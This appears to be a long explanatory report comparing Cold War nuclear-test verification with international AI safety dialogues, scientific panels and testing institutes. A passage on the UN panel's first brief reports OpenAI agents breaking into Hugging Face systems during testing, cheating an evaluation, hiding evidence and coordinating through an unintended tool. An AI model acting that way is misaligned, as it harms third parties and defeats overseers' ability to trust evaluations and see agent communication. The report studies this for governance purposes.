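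*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* is an account of the work by Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987), who took part in it. They opened the first station on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement. At each of the three sites they drilled a hole 70 to 100 metres deep for a seismometer, because the ground is quieter there than at the surface. The stations formed a triangle around the test site, 200 to 300 kilometres from it. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the instruments at first recorded background noise, earthquakes and mining blasts. Later the partners set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes to calibrate them.

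What the seismologists most needed to know was how well the rock carried seismic waves. The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens the waves, so a formula that fits American tests exaggerates explosions elsewhere. A 1965 American test in Alaska had shown how large the error could be. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula gave 300. American analysts had known since the 1960s that they needed a correction for Soviet tests, and the dispute was about its size. (Soviet censors, meanwhile, cut articles on the subject out of Western journals, including those that defended the Soviet Union.)

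The joint project found that waves from an explosion at Semipalatinsk should be more than twice as large as those from an equal explosion in Nevada, measured at the same distance. Doubling a wave's size adds 0.3 to its magnitude. An analyst who ignored this difference and used the slope of either of the two formulas that American and Soviet scientists fitted in 1959 would have mistaken a 150-kiloton Soviet test for one of 300 to 420 kilotons.

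The participants also concluded that three stations at this distance could detect explosions of about 10 tonnes. That is one-fiftieth of the detection threshold that the head of the test-ban organisation now gives for its worldwide network. But the stations were close to a known test site, so the figure shows little about detecting a secret test elsewhere.

The cooperation was unequal. The American team could not enter the Soviet test site, but it could choose where to put its stations, and its hosts supplied geological data. When Soviet seismologists came to choose their sites in November 1986, the State Department refused to let them into Nevada. They had to pick the locations from material their American colleagues gave them, and the stations in the United States did not start up until early 1988.

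Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) interviewed participants for *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a history of the Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests. The seismologists told them that specialists already knew most of the results. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the project's main effect was political, because it showed officials and the public what seismology could do and took away the chief argument against a test ban. Both worked at the institute that ran the Soviet side of the project, and events at the time give less support to their conclusion, since Reagan still refused to stop testing and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

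The clearest change was that the Soviet government had let foreigners operate scientific instruments near its main test site. A month after the first station opened, it proposed exchanging waveforms through the GSE. The stations may have made that proposal easier, but both decisions could equally have come from Gorbachev's wish to show that he was serious about arms control.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

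The two governments then organised an experiment of their own. In September 1987 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in principle to test ways of measuring each other's explosions, but disagreed on the method. The Americans insisted on their own system, CORRTEX, while the Soviets wanted seismic measurements. That December they agreed to allow both, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. Specialists from the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had come to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

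CORRTEX measures an explosion from close by. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes and shortens it. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outwards faster, so specialists can calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The method doesn't depend on how seismic waves travel through distant rock, but it requires specialists to work within a few hundred metres of another country's nuclear device.

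On 17 August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The joint statement had specified yields of 100 to 150 kilotons. The experiment compared the methods and also gave seismologists an explosion of known size at each site to check their formulas against.

In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty that provided for on-site inspections, measurements at each other's tests and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. The treaty was ratified that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the success of the experiment for this.

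Van der Vink and Paine are less impressed, arguing that Washington had delayed ratification because officials disagreed about whether to limit testing at all, and that uncertainty about verification gave opponents a convenient reason to delay. Paine worked for the NRDC, which wanted a test ban, but good evidence supports this view. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said that the United States must continue to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX also suited that policy. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, it does not work well below about 75 kilotons, so it could help verify a 150-kiloton limit but not a complete ban.

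The experiment therefore solved the problem the two governments had chosen, and it changed American attitudes towards Soviet compliance. But when President Bush sent the treaty to the Senate, his administration said it would need an unspecified period of experience with the new rules before considering further limits.

### AI scientists' dialogues

The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in Britain in October 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, has also taken part. The non-profit Safe AI Forum runs the series with local partners, which have included the Berggruen Institute in Venice and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. No government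 has authorised the participants to negotiate.

Each of the first four meetings ended with a joint statement. The signatories' main requests were:

- **Ditchley Park, October 2023:** AI developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024:** No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers.
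- **Venice, September 2024:** States should prepare together for AI emergencies and fund independent research on safety and verification.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** Developers should demonstrate that their systems are safe before deploying them, and states should agree on red lines that they can verify.

These statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on what would be dangerous. They contain no measurements, and the red lines are hard to test as written. For example, many AI systems already help write the code for their successors, and it is unclear how much human supervision would count as approval.

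*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more technical. It covers what researchers should study, which is easier to agree on than what governments should forbid. It came out of a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025 for more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese universities and from leading AI companies. The paper divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. It also notes that some safety research gives little competitive advantage, so rivals can share it, as aircraft manufacturers share information about accidents.

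The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have convened a separate dialogue on AI in war since 2019. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* in The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed red lines for nuclear weapons and critical infrastructure, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

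Jiang worries that a conflict could escalate before anyone finds out what happened. One country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental or still under investigation.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer a hotline call. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon, and she says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. A hotline would help little in an automated exchange lasting minutes, unless leaders had decided beforehand what their officers could tell the other side. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

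### Which research can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The statements of the AI dialogues are examples of coordination, while the stations in Kazakhstan were a collaboration. The closer the cooperation, the more each side may learn about the other.

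They consider three kinds of danger. Joint research might make AI more capable, either everywhere or mainly in the rival country. It might reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks. It might also give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden way to bypass the protections of a shared system. The researchers then check four areas of safety work for these dangers.

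Verification methods are well suited to cooperation between rival states, because they confirm claims that someone has already made. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not improve the model. Partners can also limit what they check, as the Open Skies Treaty limited observation flights to approved sensors with a fixed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and that a state may build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

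They also favour shared protocols, meaning written procedures and standards. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how to protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft without revealing their own defences. Such work mostly records what all sides already know, so there is little to steal. But governments or companies may write the standards to suit themselves.

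Shared infrastructure is riskier because a common research cluster could be used to train dangerous models as well as test safe ones, and a partner could tamper with it. Evaluations can also help developers improve their models, because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full abilities and developers can use the same techniques. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. Tests of a model's ability to attack computers or help build weapons may also depend on secret knowledge, while tests for false or biased answers need not.

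This is a sensible way to compare areas of research, but it relies on judgement rather than experiment. Bucknall and colleagues compared only the dangers of cooperation, not the benefits. Two of them, including one of the lead authors, work at the Safe AI Forum, so they have an interest in making cooperation possible, though they are candid about its limits. Verification also looks safest when it is least intrusive, but a method that reveals almost nothing about a data centre may not catch a state determined to cheat.

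American and Chinese academics have continued to cooperate despite their countries' rivalry, much more than their governments have. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call it a mismatch because the American delegation consisted of technical experts, led by the White House official Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The talks drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use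 nuclear weapons. However, they had negotiated the announcement but not the policy itself, and neither made his position conditional on the other's.

Interest revived in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could strengthen their defences, but none were Chinese, and it refused a request from a Chinese think tank. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, both governments said they would hold talks on AI.

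Commentators disagreed about what the talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements to place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both goals were too ambitious. They recommended regular meetings where technical experts would share methods for testing models and reducing risks, but would not bargain. Senior officials would attend to give the talks some authority.

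Their plan would be easier to start and harder to disrupt, because neither side would have to trust the other to keep a promise. Each government would also be free to withhold anything important. The GSE did useful work without negotiating a treaty, but it had an agreed task and ran trials that could fail. An exchange of best practices has no such test, so it could continue for years without anyone knowing whether the practices worked.

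In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except for what they call the technology. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term.

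The difference in names may not matter much, since both sides apparently mean the same systems. A disagreement about what counts as an incident would be more serious. If one government reported only cyberattacks while the other expected to hear about any model that escaped its developer's control, the second could wrongly take silence on the channel to mean that no model had escaped. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition partly to address this problem.

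That November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials were still setting up the channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on technology for China. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety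 Coordination* (2026). These positions leave room for a technical exchange between the two countries, but little room for a treaty.

### Objections to unofficial talks

Critics of unofficial talks object that participants cannot commit anyone to anything. The nuclear cases largely support this objection. The NRDC and its partners opened their first station within six weeks, but they could not get Soviet colleagues into Nevada or make either government stop testing. The official experiment took 11 months from agreement in principle to the first explosion, and its results helped produce a binding protocol.

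The NRDC could show that monitoring was possible, even though its own government had no wish to, because the host government wanted the project to succeed and controlled the land. The AI dialogues have not found a comparable host. An American company might be willing to let Chinese scientists test its models, but the US government could stop it. In June 2026 Washington used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and it later lifted the controls for only one of them. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive".

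Another objection is that organisers and governments choose who takes part. Soviet scientists needed permission to attend Pugwash, and the AI dialogues attract people who already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Agreement among such participants is weak evidence of what their governments, or even most of their colleagues, would accept. The Singapore meeting included more people from industry, but its participants had still chosen to attend a conference on safety.

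Governments can also select official advisers for their views. Amramina and Pilipenko note that seismologists disagreed so widely about Soviet tests that the Reagan administration could always find an expert who supported its position. Selection matters less when a group publishes measurements, because outsiders can check them without trusting the people who made them. A sceptical seismologist could reanalyse a record from Kazakhstan, whereas someone who doubts a joint statement on AI can only refuse to sign it. Joint trials of AI monitoring would give sceptics results to examine.

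The remaining objection, that contact leaks knowledge, is much stronger for AI than it was for seismology. Through the 1986 project, Soviet specialists inspected American seismometers in Dallas, found them closer to ready for use than their own, and hurried to finish a digital station of similar quality. This improved Soviet monitoring, which arguably served both sides, but did not improve Soviet bombs. Research on AI safety, however, can improve the AI itself. One standard method, training models on people's ratings of their answers, makes them both safer and more useful.

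Governments have sometimes decided that sharing safety technology with a rival was worth the risk. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each country benefited if the other's weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

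American and Chinese officials will face a similar choice if they exchange methods for testing AI models, because Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation harder to share than verification or protocols. They could begin with ways to check whether a model gives false answers, and wait to share techniques that bring out its ability to attack computers.

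## Scientific assessment panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments hesitate to share methods for testing AI models because the methods can reveal secrets. A scientific assessment panel mostly avoids this problem by working from research that is already public. Its members judge how reliable the studies are and identify where they conflict, but do not run tests or operate sensors.

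Such a panel is much easier to set up than a monitoring network, but its members depend on the evidence that others choose to collect and publish. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The figure came from a single outside study, which panel members could have criticised but had no means of replicating. AI companies also keep much of the newest evidence to themselves. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a panel that accepts only peer-reviewed research misses the industry's most recent information.

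Two international panels now assess AI in this way. Britain organised the panel that produces the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly created the other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

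Bengio oversees the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. He leads a writing team of more than 30 people, most of them from universities and research organisations. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition that the team had full discretion over the content. Outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. They use the comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee can object to a passage but cannot block it.

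The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they can also argue for milder descriptions of the risks.

The International AI Safety Report explains that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed, but it recommends no policy. This restraint probably makes it easier for countries with very different laws, such as Britain and China, to nominate advisers to the same report.

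The British government has published the report's procedures as *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The procedures require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and to describe the debate objectively. If differences remain after an attempt at consensus, the writers can note dissenting views.

How fast AI will improve is one of the most contested questions. According to the 2026 edition, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. The report uses work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make these possibilities more specific. This wide range may fairly reflect the evidence, but a government could cite it in support of almost any policy.

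The senior advisers also hold a range of views. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report lists an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN, but none from the American government. The list does not show whether Washington declined to take part or never nominated anyone, and the absence of a nominee is not evidence that American officials dispute the findings. American institutions are still well represented among the report's writers, including Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute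 of Technology.

Britain remains central to the project. Its AI Security Institute, which also tests models, provides the secretariat jointly with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. Other countries therefore have little formal say over whether the report continues.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

In 2024 a temporary UN advisory body recommended a permanent scientific panel on AI. Governments accepted the idea in September of that year in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote.

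The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) tasks the panel with "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Members write one annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The panel's remit excludes military AI, so its members cannot assess the dangers of AI in nuclear command, which American and Chinese experts discuss elsewhere.

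The UN panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, and Russia has one.

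When the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, and the other 72 member states not voting. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN not to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The United States also objected to the "nontransparent" choice of members and said it would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

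The fear of regulation does not fit the panel's mandate, since its members cannot set rules or even recommend them. The complaint about transparency has more substance, because the Assembly voted on a finished list that UN officials had selected from thousands of applicants. Britain welcomed the panel but asked its members to publish their rules for using evidence, writing reports and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

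The United States voted against the panel, but the Americans Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer could still join it because members serve in a personal capacity. Governments appointed the experts in the GSE, so a country's scientists could not have taken part if their government refused to. However, Kumar and Palmer cannot tell the panel what the US government would accept, which an expert appointed by that government might be able to do.

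Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered doubts about whether such a diverse panel could agree by noting that scientists from across the world had worked together even during the Cold War, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. The GSE supports his point, but its members were mostly seismologists who had one system to design. The AI panel includes computer scientists, a journalist and specialists in children's rights, and its subjects range from farming to the control of AI agents.

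### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March 2026. It elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. Guterres told members that their assessments would be independent of all governments and companies and of the UN itself, according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

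The panel's members wrote the report in only four months. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and described methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and the institutions that could assess these models independently are still "embryonic". An assessment panel can draw attention to this lack of expertise and institutions, but writing more reports will not fix it.

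Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the findings harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion. But it could exclude serious risks that experts still dispute, although the panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement.

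A week later, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel on this point in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They argue that 40 experts from different disciplines are bound to disagree, and that readers need to see where. They want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority views. They also note that panel members criticise companies for assessing their own products, yet rely heavily on evidence from those companies and from groups close to them. There may be little other evidence for now, but members could at least explain how they take its source into account.

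The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September, concerned a single incident that OpenAI had disclosed that July, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal testing. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel distinguished between AI systems that make mistakes because they lack ability and those that competently pursue a goal their users do not want. More capable systems make fewer ordinary mistakes but can pursue an unwanted goal more effectively. OpenAI's agents had set out to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

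dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They coordinated through a software tool that nobody had designed for communication between agents. The UN panel concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel has no right to inspect a company's systems, so a brief like this one depends on what the company and outside investigators disclose.

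On the same day, in an effort led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. Guterres noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The timing is weak evidence that the brief influenced them, because governments rarely agree on a declaration within hours of reading a report.

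Panel members were meanwhile trying to calm the public debate. At an event in New York that day, Joelle Barral, a member who works for Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

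### Money and conflicts of interest

The resolution asks the UN to support the panel from its existing resources and encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. The panel has named its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, no conditions and no published declarations of the members' own interests. They stress that this is not evidence that donors control the panel. (Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating it.)

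The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a committee review its own experts' declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public database.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in September. Ahmed alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding, but the resolution required candidates to disclose their interests, and publishing those disclosures would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

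Some members also have ties to industry. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts four who work mainly for large American technology companies (*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). These four know current systems well, but they may find it awkward to criticise their employers.

### The climate panel as a model

Both supporters and critics have called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", after the best-known assessment panel. The two bodies differ most in the role of governments. In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports.

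Line-by-line approval gives governments a sense of ownership. A minister whose officials accepted every sentence of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the science later. But approval takes time and sometimes makes the summary less candid. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised.

AI may change too quickly for a six-year assessment cycle. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slower rate in the panel's range, it would increase more than a thousandfold over one cycle. Across the panel's range, it would increase between threefold and eightfold in a single year. The trend may not last, but a report produced every six years would probably describe systems no longer in use.

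In a paper that came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically inclusive at once. They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with deep government involvement, as the IPCC does. A separate body led by independent scientists would assess the risks of the most advanced AI every year. They suggested that this body might belong to the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council, and that Britain's report should continue until a successor was ready.

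The paper warned the UN against a purely technical process led by scientists, which might dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. It favoured keeping a report like Britain's. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, helped write the 2026 edition of Britain's report.

### A council of states that the UN did not create

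*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), co-written by Robert Trager of Oxford, a main contributor to that paper, suggests how a single UN panel could combine political support with speed. It responded to a draft resolution that the UN had circulated in March 2025. The draft had two levels, a committee of 40 advisers and a committee of 20 experts, all serving as individuals. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the advisers with a council of 40 member states.

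The experts would write an annual report and try to include every credible position. The council would then vote on it. Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states. A state that lost the vote could record its dissent in a footnote.

Under these rules, no single government could veto a sentence, which should make approval faster than under the IPCC's consensus rule. But the whole report would also need a two-thirds majority, so 14 states acting together could hold it up. And if most governments disliked an accurate finding, 27 of them could rewrite it.

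| | UN draft, March 2025 | Morse and colleagues, April 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory level | 40 individuals | 40 member states | None |
| Experts | 20 | 15 to 20, plus 15 to 20 in each working group | 40 |
| Who appoints the experts | Secretary-General | Council of states, from the Secretary-General's list | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Current industry staff | Eligible if they disclose their interests | Not on the expert committee; up to three in each working group | Eligible if they disclose their interests |
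| Working groups | Expert committee decides | Four, on fixed subjects | Panel decides |
| Government changes to the report | None described | By two-thirds vote | No procedure |

The UN created a single panel of 40 experts instead of adopting the two-level draft or the council of states. Governments appoint the experts but do not approve their reports. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's reports. The preliminary report states that members had full discretion over its content, and the UN says that the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval. How members make decisions among themselves remains unclear.

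Oweke took part in the negotiations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration and more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague text. A plenary of all member governments sets the IPCC's procedures, but the AI panel had to invent its own while writing its first report. Oweke clearly sympathizes with his former clients' position, though he also sees advantages in the freedom the experts gained.

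There are two reports, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but scientists lead both. The British-backed report has narrowed its scope to complement the UN's. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2026 edition left out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio is involved in both projects, as are Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the British-backed report. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had no members in common.

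The scientist-led UN panel has not so far diluted the risks, as some feared it would. Tucker and colleagues instead criticize its preliminary report for giving too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophe and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. The panel has also worked quickly, publishing its first brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The American Enterprise Institute's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) had predicted that international bodies seeking consensus would be too slow for AI. However, briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the preliminary report left much of the detailed work for later.

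The doubt about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because the 117 governments that voted for the panel approved its members but not its findings, which they can still ignore. AEI noted that the UN cannot compel states to act on such findings, and that losing the United States or China could make its efforts ineffective. The United States voted against the panel before it had published anything. An IPCC-style approval process might have committed other governments more firmly to the findings, but it could also have given the United States a way to delay them.

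The panel plans its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). Later that year the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact and may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

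## The network of national AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. They can therefore produce their own evidence, while scientific panels depend on what others publish. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and ten institutes and similar offices now belong to an international network. Members run joint tests and publish how well the methods worked. These tests are the closest existing AI counterpart to the GSE's technical trials.

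### Ten members and a change of name

The network began with the Seoul Statement, in which governments at an AI summit in May 2024 promised to make their institutes' work complementary and compatible. But *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the American think tank CSIS, points out that the statement set no specific goals and did not say how the institutes would work together.

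The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement but take part only through the EU. Experts from the member institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024.

Before that meeting, CSIS urged the members to agree on priorities, deliverables and deadlines, and to decide who would lead. It also saw the network as a way for the United States to shape safety practices that would mainly affect American companies. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed a more detailed structure. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries that were just starting would be associates, and companies, universities and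 international organisations could be observers. A small secretariat would have permanent seats, probably for Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating seats.

The IAPS commentary also suggested that even if the United States and its allies refused to admit the Chinese government, they could accept particular Chinese scientists or university centres as associates or observers. There is no sign that they have done so. China is not on the official list of members, and no Chinese institution appears in the reports on the network's three joint tests. Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin-language tests. Informal contact is still possible, because the members hold some meetings alongside large research conferences.

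The governments built a looser network than either think tank wanted. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December 2025, lists the ten members without any tiers or voting rights. Britain is the coordinator, and the release mentions no secretariat. It also gave the group its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the network was the latest AI safety body to drop the word "safety".

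The work plan has become narrower too. IAPS researchers had hoped that members would also agree on what companies should promise in their safety policies, but the network now concentrates on how to test models. It completed its first guidance document in July 2026, 20 months after the San Francisco meeting, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document gives outside evaluators advice on choosing tests, recording results and getting a model to perform at its best. Members plan to work next on testing agents. The programme's modest scope may have helped to keep the United States in the network while it opposed the UN's scientific panel.

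### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test in October and November 2024. Each tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone could download. They chose public tests that leading models already found easy, because they wanted to study the procedure rather than the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text (SQuAD2.0):

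| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after checking | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
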